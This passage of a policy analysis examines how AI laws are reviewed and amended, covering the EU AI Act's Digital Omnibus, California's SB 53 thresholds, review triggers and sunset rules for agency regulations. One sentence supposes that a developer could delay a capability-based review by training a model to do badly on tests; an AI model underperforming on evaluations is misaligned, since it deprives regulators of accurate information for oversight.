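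Almost half of the incidents fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The Commission took a closer look at about 30% of the incidents, roughly 1,100. About two thirds of those concerned practices that were banned or might deserve a ban, and the rest the areas in Annex III.

The consultation may make respondents look more satisfied with the Act than they were. The Commission reported that a significant number of respondents considered the list of bans sufficient, but it counted everyone who left the question blank as satisfied. Slightly more than 10% asked for new bans, and around 20% asked for new or wider high-risk categories. A respondent who cared only about medical devices and skipped both questions would count as a supporter of both lists.

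The Commission proposed no change to Annex III. It found one potential gap in the bans, which did not cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse. It decided to monitor several other subjects, including chatbots for emotional support, AI in debt collection and emotion recognition in migration. One member state had suggested banning AI systems intended for developing or distributing malware. The Commission said that other EU laws seemed to cover the risk, but that it would keep monitoring it.

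This caution was reasonable because there was little evidence of how the rules worked in practice. The bans had applied since February 2025, but nobody could enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not started. The report acknowledges these limits. A yearly assessment of rules that don't yet apply can identify gaps in a list but can't measure the rules' effects.

The next assessment was due in 2026. No second report appears to have come out by early December.

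### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Legislators amended the Act two months after that report, long before the first full evaluation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties for Annex III uses were due to start. It delayed those duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

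It also added two bans covering the kinds of sexual images where the Commission had found a gap. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. A company violates them if it sells a system meant to produce such images, or one that can foreseeably produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards.

Other changes loosened the Act. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now only have to take steps towards that. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, describes this as a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. The Commission also received a delegated power to limit duties for high-risk AI systems where another EU product law protects people at least as well. This power can only loosen the rules, whereas Schrepel thought he had found one-way tightening.

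#### Why the dates moved

The main reason was that the technical standards were late. A standard explains in detail how a company can meet a general requirement, such as "accuracy", and companies that follow the official standards can presume they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, after the Omnibus had passed. Many governments were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

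The Omnibus concludes in its preamble that keeping the old date would have raised costs too much, and that the burden was already heavier than expected. This is evidence about preparing for the duties. No company had yet had to obey them, so nobody had observed their effects on companies or the public. The postponement was therefore closer to a corrected impact assessment than to the result of a retrospective review.

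In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and ASML, called for a two-year pause. The eventual delay was 16 months, and most of the Act's requirements remained. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that banks were pleased with the extra time, though from August they still had to disclose when a customer was dealing with a chatbot.

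Critics on the other side thought the EU was giving up protections before trying them. The campaign group European Digital Rights called the Commission's wider package of digital proposals a major rollback. Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act* described the Parliament's first draft response as doing little to restrain the Commission's ambitions.

The delay also has a lasting effect, because high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exception is public authorities' systems, which must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus clarifies that having a single unit on the market by then is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a company sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, the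 first sale would have had to come before August 2026.

A later evaluator should count how many systems companies launch in the last months of 2027. A sudden rise, followed by a drop in early 2028, would suggest that companies rushed launches to qualify for the exemption, and would make the exempt systems a poor comparison group.

#### Did the review lead to the new bans?

The order of events makes it less clear that the review worked as planned, even though the yearly assessment and the new bans agree closely. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the bans on 7 May 2026, according to digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), a Portuguese government summary. The Commission's report, sent thirteen days later, still described the Omnibus as under negotiation.

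The Commission's analysis may have helped before then. In March the Commission told Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the Parliament, that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes. But Bertuzzi reported at the time that lawmakers and governments were already pushing for the new bans. They would probably have acted without the review, because the spread of "nudification" apps had made the problem obvious.

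The bans also show that the Commission's control over amendments is weaker than Schrepel's study suggests. Only the Commission could propose revising the Act, which it did in November 2025 to delay and simplify it. But once it had proposed the bill, the Parliament and the member states could tighten the law by adding bans. A problem that emerges when no bill is open may still have to wait for the Commission to propose one.

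The process was also fairly quick, taking about eight months from proposal to entry into force. Schrepel argues that the Act escaped a serious flaw only by luck. Its 2021 draft classified AI systems by their purpose, which made little sense for models that can be used for many purposes. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. He thinks that if the Act had already been law, legislators would have been stuck with its original structure.

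The Omnibus is only weak evidence against this, because moving a date is easier than redesigning a law and everyone involved faced the same deadline. If they had not agreed by 2 August 2026, the high-risk duties would have begun without the standards, so the deadline put pressure on them much as an expiry date would. A proposal to redesign the chapter on general-purpose models would have no such deadline.

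#### An evaluation with less to evaluate

The Omnibus did not change Article 112, so the reviews keep their original dates, but many of the duties they are supposed to examine now start later. The table shows how many months each set of duties will have applied when a report is due, with the figure under the original timetable in brackets.

| Duties | August 2028 | August 2029 | August 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
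| High-risk uses in Annex III | 8 (24) | 20 (36) | 44 (60) |
| AI in regulated products | 0 (12) | 12 (24) | 36 (48) |
| General-purpose models | 36 (36) | 48 (48) | 72 (72) |

The Commission's rule of thumb is that an evaluation needs at least three to four years of data. Under the old timetable, the 2029 review would just have met this standard for Annex III, but now it will fall well short. In practice it will have even less data, because reports take time to write. If its data stop a year before publication, as they did in the first yearly assessment, it will cover only eight months of the Annex III duties.

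The outlook is better for the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act most relevant to frontier safety. Developers' duties under these rules began in August 2025, although the Commission could not fine them for the first year. By 2029 the Commission should have enough data to judge the rules, provided the data has been collected. The 2031 assessment is the first to come after the high-risk duties have applied for a reasonable period, but it covers enforcement rather than the Act's broader effects. Postponing the 2029 review by a year or two for the high-risk duties alone would have been a simple fix.

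### California: recommendations to the legislature

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update its definitions by regulation. The final law instead requires the Department of Technology to review them and send recommendations to the legislature every year, with the first due by 1 January 2027.

The department must consider the three definitions that together determine whom the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These include the compute threshold of 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold of $500 million. The department must take account of new evidence, consult companies, academics and open-source developers, and follow a federal definition where this is consistent with the law's aims. It should also prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before they start training and that outsiders can verify.

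These instructions are sensible, but they favour a definition based on computation over one based on a model's dangerous abilities, even if the second would fit the law's purpose better.

The list leaves out the definition of a "critical safety incident", which was the first definition to look too narrow in practice, when it did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The Government Operations Agency, which oversees the department, has recommended wider reporting, but SB 53 did not require the yearly review to consider it, and widening the statutory definition will take a bill.

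#### How long each route takes

Suppose the department recommends on 1 January 2027 that California raise its compute threshold. A legislator would introduce a bill in the first weeks of the year, both houses would have to pass it by mid-September, and the governor would have until October to sign it. An ordinary California statute then takes effect on the following 1 January. The new threshold would apply a year after the recommendation if everything went well, or two years after if the bill missed one session. The legislature can put a bill into effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

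The Attorney General could have acted faster. California agencies must normally give the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and a state office then checks that it is lawful. Such a change might take six months, and it would not have to compete with bills for legislators' time. The European Commission might take about as long, since it needs time for drafting and consultation, followed by three to six months for objections.

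California's legislature is more likely to act if the department sends it draft text with a number in it than if the department calls for further study. The American financial regulators described earlier, like the department, could not amend statutes, but Congress passed a law in response to their specific proposals.

#### The case for keeping the decision with legislators

Being able to amend the law quickly is less useful if the wrong person has that power. The compute and revenue thresholds determine which companies the state can penalise up to $1 million per violation, and the Attorney General brings those cases. Under the earlier draft, the Attorney General could have extended the law to a company and then sued it. California's voters elect the Attorney General, which provides some democratic control, but an Attorney General with strong views on technology companies could still have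 changed which companies the law covered without a vote in the legislature.

Companies also need time to plan. Preparing a large training run takes months, and a developer that designs one around a published threshold would reasonably object if an official lowered that threshold halfway through. Legislation moves slowly enough to give plenty of warning. A delegated power could offer the same protection by requiring, for instance, a year's notice before a lower threshold applies, but it would then lose much of its advantage in speed.

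The opposite danger is that a legislature never makes a technical correction. Changing a threshold wins few votes, and any bill to amend SB 53 invites companies and campaigners to fight again over the rest of it. The Omnibus, for example, began as a proposal mainly about dates and simplification but ended up softening staff training duties and adding two bans. Legislators who like the current law may keep an outdated threshold rather than risk other changes.

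The EU's arrangement seems better for a number such as the compute threshold. The Commission can change it without a new law, but elected politicians and governments have time to stop the change, so they lose less control than under the Attorney General draft. The arrangement is less suitable for deciding which practices to ban, and the AI Act leaves that to legislators. So far this assessment is based on the arrangement's design rather than its results, because the Act's first correction, the Omnibus, went through the Parliament and the Council as a new law.

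### New York and Illinois

The other two state laws make corrections harder to coordinate. New York's RAISE Act now covers largely the same models and companies as SB 53, but its definitions are in a separate statute. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that a new unit in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee developers and publish yearly reports. Those reports could give legislators evidence, as the recommendations in California could, but they can't change the statute. Illinois has also put its core duties into a statute, which only its General Assembly can amend. Suppose California raised its threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 operations and New York did not. A developer with a model at 5 × 10^26 would be free of the duties in California but would still have to write a safety framework for New York, so the change would spare it very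 little work until New York's legislature passed its own.

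## When to review: fixed dates and triggers

SB 53 requires a review of its definitions every year, the AI Act requires a full review every four years, and section 610 gives US agencies ten years to carry out a review. In *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (The Regulatory Review, 2021), Bennear and Wiener report that at least 20 US statutes call for reviews at a fixed interval, typically with no reason given for its length. At least 20 more call for reviews only "periodically" or "from time to time". Their interviews with agency staff suggested that agencies are more likely to carry out reviews that a statute requires at a clear interval.

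A law can also tie a review to a trigger instead of a date. A trigger is a measurable event or value, such as a serious accident.

### Planned adaptation

In planned adaptation, lawmakers or regulators design a rule so that they can revise it as evidence comes in. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, use the term only when someone has committed in advance to re-examine the rule afresh and there is a systematic effort to produce new facts for that review. They collected 32 US review initiatives and found that five met both conditions.

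McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32 cases because they couldn't confirm that the adaptation had happened, or because it had changed only minor requirements. Six of these were promises by agencies to review their rules every two, three or five years. In other cases, agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence, or gathered evidence but didn't change the rules. NHTSA evaluated its rules carefully but didn't qualify, because its staff knew of no case in which anyone had used the evaluations to adjust a rule. The search was informal, so five in 32 isn't a reliable rate. Planned adaptation is probably rarer among rules in general, because the researchers had asked lawyers and officials for promising examples.

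The five programmes cover air pollution, aircraft safety, drugs already on the market, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In all of them, the people who assess the evidence work separately from those who decide whether to change the rule. These arrangements came from outside the agencies. Congress, for example, required the EPA to conduct the air quality reviews.

A commitment to review also needs funding. A panel of scientists used to update the recommended daily intakes of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. Its core funding from the National Institutes of Health ended in 1995, and each review since then has needed its own sponsors. The 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies.

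Bennear and Wiener use a broader term, adaptive regulation. In a 2019 Harvard seminar on their work, Wiener used it to cover planned adaptation, experiments, responses to crises and adaptive licensing. They also distinguish changes that officials choose to make from automatic ones.

### US air quality standards

McCray and colleagues think the US air quality standards are probably the most fully developed example of planned adaptation. The EPA sets limits for six common outdoor air pollutants. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to review each limit every five years and revise it if appropriate. Congress added this requirement in 1977, as a last-minute detail while the House and Senate were reconciling their bills.

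A review starts with the EPA's research staff, who summarise the science on a pollutant. An outside panel, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, checks the summary and recommends any changes to the limits. Its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state pollution agency, according to the EPA's *Review of the National Ambient Air Quality Standards for Particulate Matter* (2020). The head of the EPA then decides, and may not consider the cost of meeting a limit.

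The limits on particulate matter (tiny particles and droplets) are the most important. Figures that McCray and colleagues cite imply that controlling it accounts for about two thirds of the estimated benefits of all US regulation. Congress gave the EPA a ten-year research programme aimed at the coming reviews, and more money for research on these particles than the agency had asked for. Without a scheduled review, researchers and their funders would have had less reason to study a limit that was already law.

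The table lists the main decisions on particulate matter since the first limits of 1971, as given in EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)*. The figures are in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Decision | Years since the last one | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | Limits apply to particles up to 10 micrometres across, not to all suspended particles |
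| 1997 | 10 | New limits for particles up to 2.5 micrometres |
| 2006 | 9 | Daily limit for the smaller particles cut from 65 to 35 |
| 2013 | 6 | Annual limit for the smaller particles cut from 15 to 12 |
| 2020 | 8 | None |
| 2024 | 3 | Annual limit for the smaller particles cut from 12 to 9 |

No regular review met the five-year deadline, but five of the six decisions changed the limits. Because studies had found that smaller particles were most strongly linked to illness, the EPA also changed what it measured. It might have done so without compulsory reviews, but probably not as quickly.

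#### Deadlines and lawsuits

The EPA began several reviews only after someone sued and a court ordered it to proceed. The agency is often late with other duties too. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours deregulation, examined more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines for factories and other fixed sources. The EPA missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

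A right to sue over a late review only helps if somebody wants the review. In April 2026 the reviews for ozone, sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, lead and carbon monoxide were all overdue, according to *NAAQS* (2026), an update from the law firm Jenner & Block. The EPA last finished a review of carbon monoxide in 2011. Environmental groups would normally have sued by then, but they expected to dislike the results of any review under the Trump administration.

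The 2024 cut came outside the five-year cycle. The EPA had kept the old limit in 2020, under the first Trump administration. Under President Biden, it identified new studies in 2021, added them to its scientific summary in 2022 and lowered the limit in 2024. The second Trump administration then asked a federal court to strike down the new limit, arguing that the law required a full review first. The court refused in June 2026. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) explains that the EPA must do a full review every five years but may revise a limit sooner after reviewing only the most relevant evidence. The court reasoned that the agency could not otherwise respond promptly to new science.

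Even this shorter route took about three years, and the EPA then missed the deadline for deciding which areas exceed the new limit. In July a judge gave it until 7 February 2027 to decide (Guillén, 2026, *Judge gives EPA deadline to issue PM2.5 designations*).

#### The fight over the panel

The panel is supposed to keep politics out of the science, but the EPA can replace its members. In 2018 the agency disbanded a specialist panel on a single pollutant while trying to speed up its reviews (Congressional Research Service, *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards*). The Biden administration dismissed the main panel in 2021, then reappointed two of its members (The Hill, *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees*). The Trump administration dismissed the panel in January 2025 (The Hill, *EPA dismisses clean air, science advisory boards*) and took more than a year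 to name a new one. *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* (Reilly and Guillén, 2026) reports that the new members include no academic researchers, who usually make up most of the panel.

A lawyer's commentary on Mondaq suggests that seats on the panel have become politically contested because courts give its advice so much weight. An expert panel for an AI law would probably attract similar fights. Staggered terms, with dismissal only for misconduct, would make it harder for one administration to replace all the members at once.

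### Choosing an interval

Bennear and Wiener argue that reviews should be more frequent where conditions change quickly and less frequent where reviews are expensive. A simple model puts numbers on this. Suppose that a review costs R and brings a rule fully up to date. The rule then drifts out of date, and the yearly cost of this grows by h each year. Over t years, that cost adds up to ht²/2. Adding the cost of one review and dividing by t gives

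average yearly cost = R/t + ht/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of the review over more years but leaves the rule out of date for longer. The average is lowest when the two terms are equal, at t = √(2R/h).

If R is $2 million and h is $0.25 million, the best interval is four years, and the average cost is $1 million a year. If h is $4 million, the best interval is one year, and the average cost is $4 million a year. Reviewing that fast-changing rule every four years would raise the average cost to $8.5 million a year. Smaller errors in the interval matter much less, since an interval twice as long as the best one raises the average cost by only 25%.

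The model assumes that every review fixes the rule, which is optimistic given the record of past programmes. If instead each review leads to an amendment with probability p, independently of the others, the term ht/2 grows by a factor of (2 − p)/p, because the rule keeps drifting from where it was after a failed review. With p at 50%, the factor is three, and the best interval for the slow-changing rule falls from four years to about 2.3. More frequent reviews help because a later one may succeed where an earlier one failed. If the legislature would never act on a review, extra reviews would waste money.

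Changing a rule also burdens firms and enforcers. McCray and colleagues note that officials find it harder to enforce a rule that may soon be weakened or repealed, and they speculate that firms prefer a badly designed rule to one that keeps changing and disrupting their plans. If each change costs firms and enforcers $6 million on top of the $2 million review, the best review interval for the slow-changing rule doubles from four years to eight.

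The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also recommends considering the pace of change and people's reliance on stable rules. Its *Periodic Retrospective Review* (2021) offers an alternative to a fixed interval, in which an agency sets only the date of the next review and chooses the following date at that review. This suits AI laws because nobody knows h for any of them. An agency could start with a guess and correct it.

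When applied to AI, the model may produce a review interval too short for a full evaluation. A yearly review can still check a number, such as a compute threshold, against existing figures.

### How fast a compute threshold goes out of date

The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI (updated November 2026). At that rate, the frontier exceeds a threshold set at its current level by a factor of 5 after one year, 25 after two and 625 after four. Because growth compounds, Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold a year widens to a factor of between 256 and 1,296 after four years.

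The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which is 5 times California's threshold and 50 times the EU's. Four more years of fivefold annual growth would bring the largest run to about 3 × 10^29 operations, or about 30,000 times the EU's threshold, in mid-2029, when the AI Act's first full review is due.

That projection may be too high. By mid-2026 the trend implied a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 operations, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known. Either growth had slowed, or developers were no longer publishing enough for outsiders to estimate their largest runs. Growth could also slow because training runs can't keep getting longer. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. If runs stopped lengthening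 and nothing else changed, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, or 160-fold over four years, though developers could make up the difference with more chips.

The thresholds go out of date much more slowly when measured by the cost of a training run. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year. If this continues, a run at a fixed threshold will need about a fifth as much spending on chips after four years (1.49^4 ≈ 4.9). For example, the chips needed for a run would fall from $100 million to about $20 million, which is still too much for most small companies.

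Whether the threshold should rise at all depends on what the law is for. If legislators want to cover only the few most capable models of the day, they need to raise it often. But if they want to cover any model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they shouldn't raise it just because larger models have appeared, and they may need to lower it as training methods improve. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, warns of "scope creep" as more models pass the threshold, but this is a problem only if those later models are harmless.

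To keep its threshold within a factor of ten of the frontier, a state would have to update it about every 17 months. California's yearly recommendations are frequent enough for this, but a bill would take another year or two to come into force, and the frontier would move by another factor of 5 to 25 in that time.

An automatic adjustment would avoid the delay. For example, a statute could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far. But one company's enormous run could then raise the threshold enough to exempt its rivals, and regulators would need to know how large that run was.

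### What could trigger a review

US aviation safety relies heavily on triggers. After a civil aircraft accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team to find the cause. It then recommends changes, and the aviation regulator decides whether to adopt them. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors had failed in flight on some DC-10s and critics had accused the manufacturer, the regulator and the White House of resisting the board's recommendations. McCray and colleagues cite a count of well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, more than 80% of which the authorities have carried out. That rate is high for a body that can't change any rule itself, though it doesn't measure how much safer transport became.

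It helps that the board has investigators ready before a crash happens and that crashes are hard to hide, much more so than AI incidents.

#### A serious incident

A review could start after a serious AI incident, or after several in one year. In California, Cal OES could keep count, since developers already report to it. But how well this trigger works would depend on the legal definition of an incident. Under SB 53's definition, the Hugging Face hack would not have started a review. A company could also keep the count down by testing its models less.

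Waiting for an incident before reviewing a rule is a poor plan if the first incident could be a catastrophe. The Center for Progressive Reform, writing about natural resources, considers adaptive management unsuitable where an outcome is irreversible. Near misses, which the NTSB studies as well as accidents, would give earlier warning.

Small counts also go up by chance. If incidents average one a year and three in one year trigger a review, chance alone will trigger a review in about 8% of years. Over ten years, the probability of at least one false alarm is 57%. An unnecessary review wastes some staff time but does little other harm, so a sensitive trigger is acceptable for reviews. An automatic change in companies' duties would need a stricter trigger.

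#### A capability score

A government institute or an independent group could test new models and start a review when the best score passes a set level. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without this training, which teaches them to work through a problem in steps before answering, had improved by 6 points a year. If a law had required a review after every 28-point rise, the interval between reviews would have shortened from about 4.7 years to two years without an amendment.

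A developer could delay the trigger by keeping its strongest model away from the testers, or by training the model to do badly on the tests. A general score might also rise because models got better at writing software, even if the abilities the law is meant to control changed little.

#### The number of companies covered

If SB 53's heavier duties applied to 5 developers in 2026 and 15 in 2029, the legislature would have good reason to check whether the law was burdening companies it never meant to cover. The attorney general could count the covered developers from revenue figures and training records, but would miss any developer that did not disclose a large training run. The total could also stay the same while the industry changed, for example if mergers removed three developers and three riskier ones took their place.

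#### A new training method

The arrival of a new technical method is the hardest trigger to write into a law. A legislator in 2022 could hardly have named reasoning models in advance, and nobody drafting the AI Act in 2021 planned for ChatGPT. A panel of experts would have to decide whether a method was new enough to warrant a review. Developers keep many methods secret, and a developer that wanted to avoid a review could describe a breakthrough as a minor refinement.

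#### Dates compared with triggers

A company can't postpone a fixed review date by hiding an incident, and everyone can plan for it, including researchers who need to have evidence ready. A fixed date may also be useful because it rules out changes at other times. Mirzoev (2004), in *Limited Commitment, Inaction and Optimal Monetary Policy*, studied central banks that announce in advance when they will revise policy, which commits them to leave it alone in between. In the model, this commitment was worth more over short horizons than the freedom to react at any time. An AI regulator faces larger surprises, so the result may not apply.

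The main drawback of a fixed date is that it does not change with events. A review due in 2029 would come two years after a dangerous new AI ability that appears in 2027, and a review due next month goes ahead even if there is nothing to learn.

The Clean Air Act, as the court read it in June 2026, combines the two approaches. The EPA can wait no longer than five years, and new evidence can justify a narrower revision sooner. But the early revision is optional, so the EPA can ignore the evidence until the five-year date, and often for years afterwards. An AI law could go further by naming the official who must act when a trigger is met, setting a deadline of perhaps 60 days, and letting outsiders sue if the official doesn't act. Adding "where appropriate", a phrase Schrepel found in most of the EU laws he studied, would make action optional again.

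### Conditions in recent AI rules and proposals

The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, included a trigger for the AI Act's high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III uses would have begun six months after the Commission decided that enough standards and other guidance were available, and those for regulated products twelve months after. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would have begun anyway on the dates that the Act now sets.

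The Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and kept only those dates. The trigger dealt directly with the late standards. But companies might have had only six months' notice, and the Commission, which was under pressure to delay the duties, would have judged whether the condition was met. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties may begin before the standards are ready, which the Omnibus was supposed to prevent.

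SB 53 leaves the conditions for stricter safeguards largely to developers. According to Orrick, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the company defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer might promise to tighten security around a model once tests show that it can help a novice make a pathogen. The developer chooses the test, runs it and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. Having an outside tester run the same test would remove part of this conflict of interest without changing the threshold.

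Some people have also proposed conditions for ending a rule. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely. The statement doesn't specify who would measure the consensus or how much agreement would be enough. If a law required 90% agreement in a survey of AI researchers, a little over a tenth of them could keep the ban in place indefinitely.

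## Expiry dates on agency rules

The EPA is years late with its review of the carbon monoxide limit, but the limit still applies, so the agency loses little by waiting. An expiry date would give officials who wanted to keep the limit a reason to finish the review. The US Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) uses this reasoning when it argues that a promise to review rules does not, by itself, give the department enough incentive to do so.

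Australia has put expiry dates on most of its agency rules. The US government has tried twice to do something similar, first for health rules and then for energy and environmental rules.

### How automatic expiry works

| | Australia, since 2005 | US health department, 2021 rule | US Executive Order 14270, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules covered | Most binding texts made under a statute | Most of the department's rules | Rules under listed energy and environmental statutes, except permitting regimes |
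| Expiry date | About ten years after registration | Ten years after issue, with five years to deal with rules from before 2011 | One year after the agency's expiry dates take effect, or at most five years for new rules |
| How a rule survives | The minister or agency makes it again | The department assesses it and, if it significantly affects small businesses, reviews it | The agency finds that an extension is warranted |
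| If nobody acts | The rule lapses | The rule would have lapsed | The rule lapses |

Executive Order 14270 requires each agency to issue a "sunset rule" that adds expiry dates to its existing regulations. The one-year period before expiry begins when the sunset rule takes effect, so regulations from 1982 and 2024 can expire on the same day. The agency must seek public comment before a regulation expires, but the comment period does not extend the date. If the agency grants no extension, under the order it must stop enforcing the regulation and remove it from the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of agency rules.

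Amending a regulation does not postpone its expiry under the order, although some agencies thought an amendment might restart the review period under section 610. The White House budget director can exempt a new rule from expiry if it reduces regulation overall. A rule that loosened a safety requirement could therefore be permanent, while one that tightened a requirement would need an extension at least every five years.

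Extending a date takes much less work than making a rule. In the Department of Energy's version, the Secretary or a delegate extends the date by signing and publishing a written determination. Australian departments must instead remake the whole text, and Parliament can reject the new version.

### Australia's ten-year limit

Australia's Legislation Act 2003 sets an expiry date for most regulations and other binding rules that ministers and agencies make under a statute. Each rule expires on the first 1 April or 1 October after it has been registered for ten years. The Attorney-General gives Parliament a list of the expiring rules about 18 months ahead, and either house can vote to keep a rule for another ten years. Otherwise the responsible department must replace the rule or let it expire.

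Many rules were older than the Act and would have come up for renewal at almost the same time. In 2012 Parliament spread out their expiry dates. It also let the Attorney-General give related rules a common expiry date, up to five years after the earliest of their original dates, so that a department could review them together. This partly answers Wiener and Bennear's complaint that governments review rules one at a time. After an official review in 2017, Parliament kept automatic expiry but allowed longer deferrals.

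A department may meet these deadlines without measuring what a rule has done. Government guidance has let departments remake a rule without a full impact analysis if they certify that it is working well and that they are not changing it much. The number of rules repealed would not show how much evaluation was done either, because a department can also meet a deadline by dropping rules that nobody uses or by merging several into one.

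### The US health department's 2021 rule

The US Department of Health and Human Services, which regulates food, medicines and hospitals, adopted its expiry rule on 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term. The rule added a penalty to section 610 by making a regulation expire after ten years unless the department had assessed whether it significantly affected small businesses and other small organisations. If the regulation did, the department also had to review it using the section's five factors.

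The department reported, as evidence of neglect, that 85% of its regulations from before 1990 had never been edited. This is weak evidence, because a regulation that was reviewed and left unchanged would also count as never edited.

The main objection was the workload. According to Brookings' *Agencies should plan now for future efforts to automatically sunset their rules*, the rule covered thousands of existing regulations, and the department promised to carry out the assessments and reviews "at little cost". By comparison, the 22 agencies in the Obama programme had completed a total of 246 reviews by August 2013. If the department had 5,000 old regulations to get through in five years, it would have needed to finish four every working day. Many would have needed only a quick check for effects on small businesses. But an overworked department could have saved time by giving every regulation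 only a quick check, or by letting regulations expire.

Santa Clara County in California and several non-profit groups sued over the rule in March 2021. The Biden administration postponed it before it took effect and withdrew it in 2022, after concluding that the reviews would take far more work than the department had estimated. No regulation expired under the rule, and no court decided whether it was lawful.

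### Three energy agencies and Executive Order 14270

Agencies had to put their sunset rules into effect by 30 September 2025, but all three discussed here missed that date. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees gas pipelines and electricity transmission between states, was about two months late. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was just over three months late, and the Department of Energy still has no sunset rule in effect.

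All three used a "direct final rule", a shortcut for uncontroversial changes. The agency publishes the final text straight away, along with an identical proposal. If someone raises a serious objection, the agency withdraws the final text, or the disputed part, and deals with the comments through the normal procedure.

#### FERC

The order covers regulations issued under the Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act, the two statutes behind much of FERC's work. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations* (2025), some had speculated that the list would be broader and have far-reaching implications for the industry. The final list contained 53 regulations, mainly on administrative matters.

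The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (2025) excluded from its sunset rule the regulations it needs to fulfil its statutory duties and those that belong to its permitting regimes. It then looked for regulations that were outdated, duplicated or seldom used. Nearly half of the 53 regulations in the rule refer to statutes, rules or transitional periods that no longer exist. Seventeen set out how to apply for relief under now-repealed provisions of a 1978 gas law. One covers a changeover that ended in July 2005, and others concern paper copies of maps and the wording of public notices.

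FERC gave a reason for each regulation, usually in a sentence or two and never with an estimate of costs or benefits. *FERC Streamlines Rules with Sunset Provisions* (2025), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, says the rule would change "not much" for two common kinds of filing.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) dropped one of the 53 dates after receiving one significant adverse comment, as its *Implementation of the Executive Order Entitled “Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting”* (2025) records. The date would have ended a regulation that makes industry standards for smart electricity grids available as voluntary guidance. In a correction with the same title, FERC (2026) removed another date that it had added to its gas rules by mistake two months earlier. If the mistake had gone unnoticed for a year, part of a regulation that FERC meant to keep could have lapsed.

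The other 52 regulations expire on 5 December 2026 unless FERC extends them. In mid-August, *Petitions for Adjustments Under the NGPA* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, still listed that date for the gas-law provisions. FERC doesn't appear to have published an extension since. It may not ask for comments again, because it treated the 30-day comment period in autumn 2025 as the public's opportunity to discuss costs and benefits. That period closed more than a year before the expiry date, so the regulations can lapse without anyone reviewing them again.

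#### The nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission read the order even more narrowly. In *The Sunset Rule* (2025), it treated all its standards for licence holders and applicants as part of a permitting regime, which the order exempts. It also excluded the regulations it needed to protect public health and safety. These exclusions covered the "vast majority" of its regulations.

The NRC added sunset dates to some regulations even though it said the order did not cover them. These included one set of hearing procedures that it had last used in the 1970s and two that it had never used. Several others repeated record-keeping duties found elsewhere. According to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule Adding Conditional Sunset Dates* (2026), these regulations expire on 8 January 2027.

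One regulation on the list requires an assessment of what would happen to a new reactor if someone deliberately crashed a large aircraft into it. When the NRC adopted the requirement, it estimated the costs in dollars but not the benefits. It described the main benefit as an "improvement in knowledge" and judged this worth the cost. In 2025 it reached the opposite conclusion for future reactors, arguing that newer regulations offered other ways to examine such events and that ending this one would not make any operating plant less safe.

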